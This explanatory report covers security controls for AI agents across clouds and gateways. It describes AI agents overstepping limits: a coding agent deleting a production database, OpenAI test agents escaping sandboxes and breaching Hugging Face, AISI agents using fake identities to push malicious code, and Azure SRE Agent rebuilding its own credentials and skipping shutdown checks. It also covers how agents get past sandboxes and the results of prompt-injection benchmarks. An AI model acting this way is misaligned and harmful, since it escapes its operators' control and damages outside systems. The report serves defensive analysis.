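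One remedy is to give verified customers access that others don't have. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards, especially for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos lacks those safeguards and is available only to approved partners, according to Anthropic's list of its most capable models. An approved security company can use Mythos for work that Fable's safeguards might block.

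Wider access can also bring closer monitoring. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers some of its Opus and Sonnet models. Google logs all prompts and responses for Mythos and Fable, and its terms put use under the program in the same category but exempt other use of those Opus and Sonnet models. However, Google Cloud doesn't currently support the program, so a security company that Anthropic has verified can't use that status there.

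Verification also makes the base-rate problem worse within the approved group. If vetting reduced harmful requests from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, only about 1 in 10,500 of the same detector's flags would be correct. Reviewers would have even more reason to ignore the flags, even though a thief using an approved customer's stolen credentials would also gain the wider access. Anthropic reports that some attempted misuse has involved stolen enterprise credentials, and that such misuse is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior.

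## Which agent actions the controls reach

Monitoring, like every other control described so far, works only on requests that pass through it. If the finance manager also uses a browser assistant that logs in to the bank's website, the wholesaler's gateway cannot monitor or block the payments the assistant makes there.

The share of an agent's consequential actions that pass through a given control is called coverage. If *A* is the set of consequential actions that a company's agents take, and *G* is the set of actions that pass through the control, coverage is

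|*A* ∩ *G*| / |*A*|

Counting payments can overstate how much of the money a control covers. Suppose the wholesaler's agents make 1,000 payments in a month. The gateway handles 980 of them, averaging $2,000, and the browser assistant makes the other 20, averaging $50,000. The gateway covers 98% of the payments but only 66% of the money.

Even the lower figure overstates the protection against an attack, because it is based on the routes agents took when nothing was wrong. A model that has read hidden instructions, or that keeps working on a task after the gateway refuses a call, may use any other route it has. A company therefore needs to know whether its agents have any uncovered route to their most dangerous actions, however rarely they use it.

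### Five places an agent can run

The table shows which controls apply before a request reaches its destination. In all five cases, the receiving service can add its own login checks, rules and limits.

| Where the agent runs | Identity and tokens | Rules, rate limits and history | Risk checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud's own agent platform | Its own identity and a narrow role | Apply to every call routed through the gateway | Content filters, misuse monitoring and sometimes anomaly detection |
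| Rented machines | A narrow role for the cloud's own services | Apply only if the customer adds a gateway | Misuse monitoring by the model's seller, if there is one |
| A developer's laptop (coding assistants) | Often the developer's own credentials | Ordinary cloud permissions apply to every call, but agent-specific rules only to some | Misuse monitoring by the model's seller |
| A personal-agent service | The user's login or an OAuth token | Those the agent's company chooses | Those the agent's company chooses |
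| Private hardware, with an open-weight model | Whatever the receiving service requires | Only those the owner installs | Only those the owner installs |

The accounts agent belongs in the first row, which has the best coverage, but its program could still bypass the gateway and contact the payments firm directly unless the wholesaler restricts its outgoing connections. On a rented machine, the agent can have the same AWS role, session policies and permission boundary, but the wholesaler has to set up the gateway and route the calls through it.

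A company has less control over an agent that another firm hosts. It mostly has to rely on the permissions it grants and the records the vendor shares. AWS lists third-party platforms as a separate place where agents run, but its advice focuses on laptops and on hosting that the customer controls.

### Direct calls and a deleted database

Coding assistants usually have general-purpose tools such as a command line, and AWS acknowledges that they can use these to call its services directly. Rules based on the labels that AWS's MCP servers add don't affect these direct calls, but the developer's ordinary permissions still apply.

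Outside AWS, too, a control attached to a route covers only that route, while one attached to an identity or a resource covers every route that uses it. AWS recommends two ways to narrow the gap, neither of which requires the service to recognize an agent. A company that hosts its own agents can remove general-purpose tools from those that don't need them. It can also set up a data perimeter, a group of policies that accept requests only from trusted identities and expected networks.

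Records can have gaps even on the covered route. AWS classifies the calls its MCP servers make to other services as "data events," and customers have to turn on logging for these. A company that hasn't done so won't have those calls in its logs if it needs to reconstruct what its agents did.

In April 2026, a coding agent used a single direct call to delete the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor, and the deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

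PocketOS kept the database with the cloud host Railway. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, is Railway's own account of the incident. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to call Railway's API. It was working on an unrelated problem and chose to delete the database as a step toward fixing it, though nobody had told it to. The token was valid, so Railway's system carried out the request as it would for any deployment script.

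Railway already had better controls, but none of them covered this call. It offered tokens limited to a single project, but the token used here gave access to the whole account. Its MCP server used short-lived tokens, but the agent didn't go through it. A person who deleted a database from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted databases immediately. A rate limit wouldn't have helped, because one call did all the damage.

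PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said Railway had allowed the call to wipe the backups too, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. But Railway says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that it later recovered all the data.

Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API. This is a good fix because it covers every caller, including scripts, people and unidentified agents. A bank could use a similar delay by holding the first payment to any new account for a day. Abdelwahab's claim that the MCP server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is less convincing, because an agent can misuse an approved tool, and the PocketOS agent never used the server.

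### Personal agents in other people's accounts

Consumer agents act through accounts their users already have. For example, an agent might answer its user's email or shop on a website where the user is a customer.

The information available to the receiving service depends on how the user connects the agent. Suppose a clerk at the wholesaler links a personal agent to a work mailbox through OAuth. The mail service can record the names of both the clerk and the agent's app, and the wholesaler's administrator can block the app without locking out the clerk. If the agent instead signs in to a supplier's website as the clerk, the session looks like an ordinary customer's. The request may come from a data center's network address or carry the agent company's signature, but neither is guaranteed. In both cases, the service receives the agent's action but not the conversation that led to it.

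The agent's company can see much more. If it runs the agent on its own servers, it can see the user's request and the resulting actions, and it can change a rule for all its users at once. But it doesn't know which suppliers the wholesaler has approved. The wholesaler can't give that list to an agent it doesn't run, so it has to rely on the mailbox's settings and the bank's approval rules.

### Open-weight models on private hardware

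When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machines, no model provider can monitor the prompts or close the account. Some users have legitimate reasons to run models this way. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, needed to analyze more than 17,000 events from an intrusion into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own infrastructure, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider.

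An attacker can have the same freedom. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities of the models behind that intrusion. The agents that the controls cover least would then be capable of serious attacks.

Other companies can still block some actions of an agent running on private hardware. The agent needs a bank to send money and usually needs a mail provider to send email. Each company can refuse a request, but it must decide using only its own information. Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it, or whether that model ran on a commercial service or on the attacker's own machines.

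### Alerts that didn't stop the Hugging Face intrusion

The intruders were OpenAI's test agents. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws and had turned off some of the safeguards in the models its customers use. The agents ran in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet, but they could install software through an internal package service that had internet access.

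The agents exploited flaws in the package service, a trusted program, to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to connect on July 9, and the agent then got out through that service.

Identity controls were weak too. Many test runs shared one credential for the package service, so it didn't identify which agent was acting. Without exploiting any flaw, agents used it to leave each other messages. Later they found Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and used them. Between July 11 and July 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

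OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools noticed problems three times before that and once afterwards:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On July 5, after the package service had crashed, another alert led staff to take it offline, revoke credentials and add new restrictions. The evaluations resumed two days later.
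- On July 19, an alert about unusual identity-related API calls finally led OpenAI to shut the evaluation down.

Better detection might not have been enough, because people had already seen part of the problem and let the work continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Each company had part of the evidence. Hugging Face's anomaly detection caught the intrusion, and the company announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. The companies did not compare the stolen credentials until July 20, when they realized that they might be investigating the same incident.

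OpenAI thinks its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have helped, but it hadn't run them on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors for its investigation using what it learned from the incident. Separate credentials for each run and a complete block on outgoing traffic are less sophisticated, but they don't depend on anyone interpreting the agents' reasoning correctly. OpenAI initially imposed such a block on all of these research workloads during its response.

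### Unsanctioned actions inside the sandbox

Later that month, agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took unsanctioned actions on the live internet without breaking out of any containment. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, using seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. If each run used one model, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, included unsanctioned actions. AISI warns against treating the actions as separate incidents, because most were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

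In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It created fake identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer into accepting the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and given the agents open internet access, so neither control could stop them. On July 28, general security monitoring raised an alert after detecting data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour, but the agents' activity had begun on July 25. An agent that used only ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

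Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an "authority failure," in which an agent has more access than its task requires. Bhushan contrasts it with the "containment failure" at OpenAI, where agents defeated the controls meant to isolate them. The two failures need different remedies. A stronger sandbox would have made escape harder at OpenAI, but it would not have helped AISI unless someone had also narrowed what the agents were allowed to do.

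AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind of evaluation. It granted internet access so that agents could download tools, so a suitable rule might allow downloads but block new accounts, messages and code contributions. A list of approved websites couldn't enforce that rule if it had to include GitHub, because agents could do all of these things there. The controls would have to examine each request, as the wholesaler's gateway does with payments.

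Neither incident shows how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because both organizations had removed safeguards to test what the models could do. The PocketOS deletion is better evidence that normal work carries some risk, though it is only one case.

### Controls around the agent's program

A company that can't send every call through a gateway can put a boundary around the program that makes the calls. The chip company NVIDIA develops OpenShell, open-source software that runs an agent inside a sandbox and applies rules from outside the model. Because the boundary surrounds the whole program, it can apply to a command-line request as well as an MCP call. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* cites the summer's incidents as evidence that the location of security controls matters.

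OpenShell could extend coverage well beyond the cloud platforms. NVIDIA (2026) announced in June that it was working with Microsoft to bring OpenShell to personal agents on Windows. Canonical and Red Hat, which sell versions of the Linux operating system, are integrating it for PCs, data centers and clouds. Red Hat presents it as a single policy layer for all of a company's agents, although engineers are still connecting it to Red Hat's AI products.

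These plans would help a company control coding assistants on its laptops or an open-weight model on its own servers. They wouldn't constrain a machine's owner who wants the agent to do harm, because the owner decides whether to install the control software and what rules to give it.

On September 28, NVIDIA (2026) introduced the Open Agent Safety Platform, a reference design with software and hardware controls. It combines OpenShell with Sentry, a watchdog that runs on separate hardware, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform can use that separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its sandbox. The hardware monitoring is optional, according to Jadhav's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (2026).

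On July 9, two of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. An agent with that much control could tamper with a monitor running on the same machine, but would have a much harder time reaching one on separate hardware. That hardware is optional, and companies that don't use it don't get this protection.

NVIDIA says the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, TechSpot reports. This is plausible, but the agents reached the internet through a service they had permission to use, so the watchdog would have had to classify that traffic as an escape. Someone would also have had to act on the alarm or let the system act by itself. The case for the platform is weaker still in an incident like AISI's, where no agent tried to escape and the platform would have helped only if AISI had given it rules against contacting strangers or submitting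 code.

### Agents that nobody registered

A company also can't protect itself from agents it doesn't know about. Blycha and colleagues believe that people in most organizations now use agents without approval, and that directors are often unaware of it. This is an informed impression, as they cite no survey or figure. If they are right, many companies that calculate their coverage will overestimate it, because they will leave the unapproved agents' actions out of *A*.

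The wholesaler could get a better estimate by comparing the bank's list of payments with the gateway's log each month. A payment that appears only on the bank's list bypassed the gateway, and somebody should find out who or what sent it. But if an agent used the finance manager's login, the bank's record will look the same as if the manager had made the payment by hand.

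## Making controls work across several clouds

A company can register every agent it runs and still lose track of one whose work spans several clouds. Suppose the accounts agent and its model stay on AWS, the wholesaler moves its invoices and supplier list to Google Cloud, and the payments firm runs its MCP server on Microsoft's Azure. To pay one invoice, the agent must now pass three sets of login checks and permissions, and no single company's logs cover the whole job.

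To keep the controls it had on one cloud, the wholesaler needs five facts to cross each boundary:

| What has to cross | Main candidates | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is calling | SPIFFE certificates, WIMSE | SPIFFE is in use; WIMSE is in development |
| For whom it acts | OAuth token exchange, identity assertion grants | Token exchange is a finished standard; the grants are in development |
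| What it may do | OAuth scopes, Rich Authorization Requests, transaction tokens | The first two are finished; transaction tokens are in development |
| What it has already done | No shared standard | Each provider keeps its own history |
| Whether someone has revoked its access | Shared Signals Framework | Finished, but each service decides whether to use it |

### Carrying identity between clouds

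SPIFFE certificates work across clouds only if each side trusts the other's signing keys. A service on Google Cloud can check a certificate issued to an agent on AWS once administrators have given the service the issuer's public keys, an arrangement called federation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is working to standardize how programs prove their identity across such boundaries through an effort called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments).

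Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) surveyed about 80 sources in *AI Identity* and found that confirming an agent's identity was the most mature part of the problem. They rated SPIFFE and WIMSE together as production-ready for identity only, because neither determines what an agent may do. A more ambitious IETF draft, AIMS, combines existing standards into one design for agents, but its security sections were unfinished when they reviewed it in April.

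The payments firm also needs to know that the agent acts for the finance manager. JFrog's *Propagating User Identity From AI Agents to Your Tools* describes three ways for AWS's gateway to pass on the manager's identity. It can copy the identity into a request header, which the receiving service must be set up to trust. It can have the manager log in to the other service separately and store the resulting token. Or it can exchange the manager's existing token for a narrower one that the other service accepts. The exchange is usually the best choice because the manager doesn't have to log in again and the gateway has fewer stored tokens to protect. But before the first payment, the two companies have to agree on whose tokens to accept.

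A proposed OAuth extension, the identity assertion grant, would make that agreement easier to manage. The wholesaler's login system would issue a signed statement about the manager, and the agent's program would exchange it for a token from the payments firm. The wholesaler could then control these connections centrally, without asking each employee to approve them. MCP's July 2026 release includes an extension for this approach, Enterprise Managed Authorization.

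The same release fixes a security flaw that matters more as the number of clouds grows. An agent that uses several token issuers can confuse them, so an attacker who controls one issuer may be able to get a login code meant for another. According to the Model Context Protocol project, an agent's program must now check the issuer's name, if the issuer provides it, before exchanging a login code for a token. The program also must not use one issuer's credentials with another.

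For calls into AWS, a customer has to choose one of two login modes for each agent it hosts there, according to *Inbound auth for AgentCore with agentgateway*, a post from the gateway vendor Solo.io. One mode identifies the user but has no built-in way to show that an agent is acting for that user. The other reliably identifies the calling program but receives the user's name as plain text. Solo.io has an interest in pointing out these gaps, but AWS confirms that it doesn't verify that name and relies on the calling program to supply the right one. For payments, the wholesaler should therefore use the first mode and record the agent's identity separately.

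Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced for agents to find and work with each other, fills in little of this. An agent publishes a card describing what it can do, and a signature shows that nobody has altered the card. Otsuka and colleagues note that A2A leaves identity and permissions to other protocols. If the accounts agent found a tax-checking agent through its card, the wholesaler would still need to decide what the tax-checking agent may read.

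Better standards also won't help companies that don't use the existing ones. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organizations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% had them use shared API keys.

### Cutting off an agent on three clouds

When the wholesaler withdraws the agent's access, each cloud provider needs to know. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework gives companies a common way to share such changes. One service sends a signed notice, for example that a session is no longer valid, to every service that has subscribed. The company running the receiving service then decides how to respond.

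For service *i*, let *Lᵢ* be the time left on the agent's token and *dᵢ* the time until a revocation notice takes effect there. If nobody issues a new token in the meantime, the agent loses its last access after

max*ᵢ* min(*Lᵢ*, *dᵢ*)

Suppose the payments firm acts on a notice within 30 seconds and AWS blocks the agent within a minute, but the service that holds the supplier list doesn't subscribe to notices and has issued a one-hour token. At one payment a second, the agent could send 30 more payments, compared with 600 if the payments firm waited for a ten-minute token to expire. But the agent could keep reading the supplier list for an hour. The wholesaler should therefore use the shortest tokens with services that don't accept notices.

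The notice also has to identify the agent with an ID the receiver recognizes. Google Cloud may identify it by a SPIFFE ID and the payments firm by an OAuth client ID. Someone has to keep a list of which IDs refer to the same agent, or some notices will match no account. The list also has to include any agents to which the first one delegated work.

### What MCP's headers carry

MCP gives the three clouds a common format for tool calls. Since July, the `Mcp-Name` header has carried the tool's name, and a second header, `Mcp-Method`, gives the type of operation. AWS and Cloudflare announced support on the day of the release. The payments firm could therefore block every call to a tool that adds new payees, whichever cloud the call came from.

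These two headers don't contain the amount, the account number or the name of the person who wants the payment. A request includes the name of the program that sent it, but the program fills in that name itself, so an enforcement point should rely on the access token instead.

The July revision also removed MCP's own session ID, so a gateway on another cloud no longer has a standard session field for connecting a payment with earlier ones. The change makes large services easier to run, because any copy of a server can now answer any request without looking up previous requests. If a tool needs to keep information between calls, its server can issue a reference that the model includes in later calls. This is reasonable for tracking a draft order but would be a bad basis for a spending limit, because the model could leave the reference out or ask for a new one.

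### Where AWS's history stops

AWS fills this gap with its own session ID, but only inside a limited area. *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes how the first gateway creates a signed token containing the session ID, the original caller's identity and a list of the AWS agent services the request has passed through. The token lasts 15 minutes. When AWS hosts the agent, it exchanges the token for a new one before each tool call, so the next gateway can find the same history.

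This works only within one AWS account and region. Suppose the wholesaler's German subsidiary has its own AWS account with its own gateway in Frankfurt, and both gateways have the rule that limits payments to $5,000 per supplier per day. An agent that uses both can pay the supplier $5,000 through each, because neither gateway counts the other's payments. With *n* separate histories, a cap of *C* becomes a cap of

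*n* × *C*

A subsidiary that used AWS's Milan region would have no running total at all, because AWS doesn't offer temporal policies there.

An agent's identity and ordinary permissions can carry across AWS accounts, but its history can't. In AWS's example of a shared support agent, a customer with a separate AWS account can call the agent if policies on both sides allow it.

Another failure can occur even inside one account. Suppose the agent's call leaves AWS's agent platform, passes through a gateway that the wholesaler runs on Google Cloud, and returns to a second AWS gateway. The wholesaler has to write code that makes the outside gateway forward AWS's token. If the token is lost and the call arrives without a session ID, the AWS gateway rejects it, which is inconvenient but safe. It's more dangerous if the outside gateway supplies a new session ID, because the payment then goes through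 with an empty history and no visible sign of a problem. Even the old session ID wouldn't help if the outside gateway logged in under its own name, because AWS keeps a separate history for each caller.

Forwarding the token to Azure wouldn't let the payments firm add up earlier payments either, because only AWS can read the token, and the token identifies the history without containing it. To limit the total across every cloud, the wholesaler again has to rely on the payments firm or the bank.

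### One payment limit in two languages

A shared language for rules, such as Cedar, might solve part of the problem. AWS contributed Cedar in late 2025 to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source cloud software. InfoQ reports that Cedar is at the sandbox stage, the foundation's earliest. Dogwood is also open source, so another cloud could adopt it, but AWS wasn't yet accepting outside contributions when it released the code, so a competitor would have little say in its development.

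Even if every cloud adopted Cedar, the wholesaler couldn't simply copy its rules. Suppose it wants the payments firm's Azure gateway to refuse payments over $5,000, so that the limit also covers agents that bypass the AWS gateway. On AWS, the rule might be:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___create_payment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"accounts-gateway"
)
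when { context.input.amount > 5000 };
```

Azure API Management uses XML with conditions written in the programming language C#. A simplified version of the same rule is:

```
<choose>
  <when condition="@(
    context.Request.Headers.GetValueOrDefault("Mcp-Name", "")
      == "create_payment"
    && (decimal)context.Request.Body.As<JObject>(
      preserveContent: true)["params"]["arguments"]["amount"]
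      > 5000)">
    <return-response>
      <set-status code="403" reason="Payment over limit" />
    </return-response>
  </when>
</choose>
```

The tool has a different name in each rule. On AWS, the gateway adds "Payments," the wholesaler's label for its connection to the payments firm, to the front of the tool's name. The Azure gateway receives only "create_payment." The AWS rule also names a gateway that doesn't exist on Azure. If the wholesaler translated the syntax but kept the AWS tool name, the Azure condition would never match, and every payment would pass this check.

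The two gateways also treat unexpected calls differently. AWS's engine refuses them by default, while the Azure rule stops only the calls it describes. If an older program left out the `Mcp-Name` header, the Azure gateway would let a payment of any size through. The payments firm could fix this by refusing calls without the header. A proof about the Cedar rule wouldn't reveal the gap, because the proof doesn't apply to the C# version. Before relying on the translation, the firm should send both gateways the same test payments, including one for exactly $5,000 and one with no header.

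Rules about people are harder to translate between clouds, because AWS treats the user or program in the token as the principal, while Google treats the agent as the principal. A rule that allows a wholesaler's finance manager to make payments could therefore work on AWS but have no direct equivalent on Google Cloud, where the wholesaler would have to name the agent in the rule and check the manager's identity some other way.

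Tools differ as much as clouds do. Dogwood can generate its list of actions from the tools an MCP server offers, which helps when two clouds use the same server. But if the wholesaler switched to another payments firm, that firm might call its tool "transfer_funds" and its account field "recipient," as in AWS's example, and the wholesaler would have to rewrite its rules even if it stayed on the same cloud. A study cited by Surapani and colleagues counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, so a single vocabulary for all of them is unlikely. A shared vocabulary for a few dangerous actions, such as paying money or deleting data, seems much easier to achieve.

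AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation specification, instead standardizes the request that a gateway sends to a decision point to find out whether a call may proceed. The wholesaler could then keep one set of rules in one place and use it for the gateways on all three clouds. It would still need a table showing that "Payments___create_payment" and "create_payment" are the same action, but that table would be easier to maintain than three copies of every rule.

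### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

The US government has started to encourage common standards. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to address security, identity and interoperability (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the initiative, which supports industry-led standards, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The center asked the public about threats to agents and ways to monitor them, and planned April listening sessions for finance, healthcare and education.

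The NCCoE's identity project has gone into more detail. Its concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, in addition to NIST's two posts. The project still has no draft description, which normally comes before a call for companies to take part. So far, NIST has produced consultations and general advice, but no tested design that the wholesaler could copy.

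The project may eventually produce one. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* describes a proposed demonstration in NIST's laboratories, using commercial products, that would lead to a practical guide. The project would cover agents in enterprise settings, which suits the wholesaler, which controls its own agent, better than a website that receives agents from strangers. Following the guide would be voluntary, but Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence government purchasing and financial regulators' expectations, so a bank might adopt it long before any law required it.

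NIST wants to build on today's identity standards, but Otsuka and colleagues argue that agents need a new design because they are easy to copy and can behave differently when given the same input. Otsuka and colleagues are right that no credential can guarantee what an agent will do, but the wholesaler can check each payment separately. Its more immediate problem is getting three companies to recognize the same agent, and the existing standards are a good basis for that.

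### Neutral and provider-run gateways

A company that doesn't want to wait for standards can buy a gateway from a firm that isn't tied to any cloud and send all its agents' calls through it. The wholesaler would then have one set of rules and one log, and the gateway could keep a single running total for payments from every cloud. NHI Mgmt Group's *Identity aware agents need cloud neutral governance beyond AWS* argues that a cloud's own controls for agents work only inside that cloud, and that identity and policy should travel with the agent. AWS's account and region limits support this, at least for rules that depend on history.

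NHI Mgmt Group thinks it is best to apply policy before a token is issued. One outside issuer could apply the same policy for all three clouds, and an agent it refused would have no token to present to any of them. The wholesaler would still need to check each call, because the issuer decides before the agent has read the invoice.

A neutral gateway has serious disadvantages too. It may hold credentials for all three clouds, so an attacker who broke into it could do more damage than one who broke into a single provider's gateway. Unlike AWS, it also can't stop an agent from calling an AWS service directly. And if a call passes through a neutral gateway between two AWS gateways, the wholesaler has to maintain the code that forwards AWS's token.

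Google offers a compromise by opening its own gateway to 14 security and identity companies (Verma and Katkade). Google's gateway still intercepts the calls, but it can apply Okta's access decisions and data-protection rules that a customer has already written for Broadcom's or Netskope's products. Okta can also automatically register agents that a customer creates on Google Cloud, which reduces the number of agents that nobody knows about.

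The wholesaler would probably do better to separate decisions from enforcement in this way than to put a single neutral gateway in front of everything. Each cloud would keep blocking calls to its own services, while an outside company made the decisions that have to be the same everywhere. The payments firm would keep the running total. The main drawback is that all three clouds would depend on the outside company. If its service went down, each gateway would have to block the agent's calls or use a saved copy of the rules, which might still allow an agent whose access the wholesaler had just revoked.

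## Platform controls compared with safeguards inside the model

Even if all three clouds applied the same rules to the accounts agent, those rules would act only on the calls it makes. Model-level safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful tasks, affect whether the model proposes a call in the first place. Each layer therefore handles some harms better than others.

| Harm | What platform controls can do | What model-level safeguards can do |
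|---|---|---|
| Mistaken deletion | Refuse or delay the deletion | Make the mistake rarer |
| Prompt injection | Block calls that break a rule, whatever text led to them | Resist most planted instructions, including those that ask for a permitted call |
| Malicious user | Hold the agent to the user's own permissions | Refuse tasks that would harm outsiders |
| Agent pursuing its own aim | Limit the damage on the routes they cover | Make the agent less likely to try |
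| Authorized but unwise payment | Limit its size and recipient | Flag a problem if the documents reveal one |
| Harmful persuasion | Filter some text and slow mass posting | Decline to write it |

### Mistaken deletions

AWS bases its advice to "assume an agent can do anything within its granted entitlements" on a comparison between agents and the people who used to hold those entitlements. An administrator can safely have permission to delete every stored file because they know which files matter. An agent with the same role may not know this, and it can make thousands of calls in seconds. In one of AWS's examples, an agent analyzing storage costs wrongly concludes that busy production data is unused and deletes it to save money.

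An agent that analyzes costs only needs to read data, so a role without delete permission prevents it from deleting anything by mistake. Better training would make such mistakes rarer, but it can't supply facts about the company that the model was never given.

Microsoft came to a similar view after a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. The agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, according to Microsoft's documentation. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), by the Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, describes four failures, none of which involved an attacker:

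- During an early test, the agent's GitHub credential expired. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login process, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new credentials to a file.
- The agent needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for it, so it uploaded the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- It found a password in a customer's code, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.
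- It had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. When the logging service failed after the third check, the agent relied on its memory of a similar case and shut a machine down anyway.

The agent's instructions prohibited sending data out, but the network allowed the upload. Microsoft has since moved the code the model writes into a small virtual machine and keeps the program that enforces policy outside it. Connections to the internet fail unless a policy permits them. Tools inside the machine get a placeholder instead of a credential, and a proxy outside swaps the placeholder for a real credential that works for one operation at one destination. The agent can no longer rebuild a login because it never holds a real credential. Microsoft is still piloting a filter for passwords that appear in a tool's output.

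The shutdown is harder to prevent because the agent had permission to do it. Microsoft currently lets the agent read freely, requires a person's approval before it changes anything, and doesn't let it delete. Microsoft wants to relax this rule because a person who approves every change is still operating the system one click at a time. It is building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and whether the evidence for it is current. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of the design.

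Microsoft's account gives no failure rates from before or after the changes, and Microsoft sells the product. The incidents are still credible because they are embarrassing to the company. Microsoft also admits to recent gaps, including an action it had blocked in one tool that the agent could still perform through another. Even so, platform controls have their clearest advantage with deletions, because a missing permission or a 48-hour delay works even if nobody understands why the model made its mistake.

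### Prompt injection

Several research teams have measured how well permission enforcement protects against prompt injection. The experiments below use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent performs tasks such as banking and booking travel while reading data that contains an attacker's instructions.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested enforcement separately from the model's own resistance. The researchers had the agent's program insert the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. With enforcement on, attacks succeeded in 18 of 609 combinations of task and attack (3%). Some of the 609 would have failed even without enforcement, for example because the agent hadn't yet read the data the attacker wanted, so enforcement missed a somewhat higher share of the workable attacks.

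In 14 of the 18 cases, the attack used the same type of action as the task. The wholesaler would have this problem if, during a payment run, a poisoned invoice contained an instruction to make a payment. Its gateway also checks the account number, so it would block a payment to a stranger but allow an extra payment to an approved supplier.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested policies with live models, including Claude Opus 4.7, under conditions that heavily favored the attacker. The agent passed everything it read to helper agents. When a helper received data with a planted instruction, the researchers replaced its entire prompt, including its original task, with the attacker's text. Without policies, up to 42% of the injections succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, no call that broke a policy could go through, but the agents completed fewer tasks because the policies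 also blocked some legitimate steps.

Policy enforcement can leave many ordinary tasks unfinished. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs, repeating the whole set five times. The agent completed 62.5% of the ordinary tasks under a policy based on where each piece of data came from, and 33.2% under one that restricts how information flows. With a much simpler defense, which repeats the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, it completed 83.7%. The gap between the data-origin policy and the repeated request was narrower under attack, with completion rates of 63.8% and 72.5%, probably because some attacks distracted the agent from the user's task.

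A filter that reads text can reduce task completion just as much. In *AutoDojo* (2026), DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of its tasks with no added defense, and a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. The PIGuard filter stopped all of those attacks but reduced task completion to 54.4%. Attacks that AutoDojo generated still succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% of the time on banking tasks.

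Training has made newer models much harder to fool. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 scenarios as a browser agent, though if those scenarios were independent, that result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, which arrive in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The tests differ, so they don't show which model is safer.

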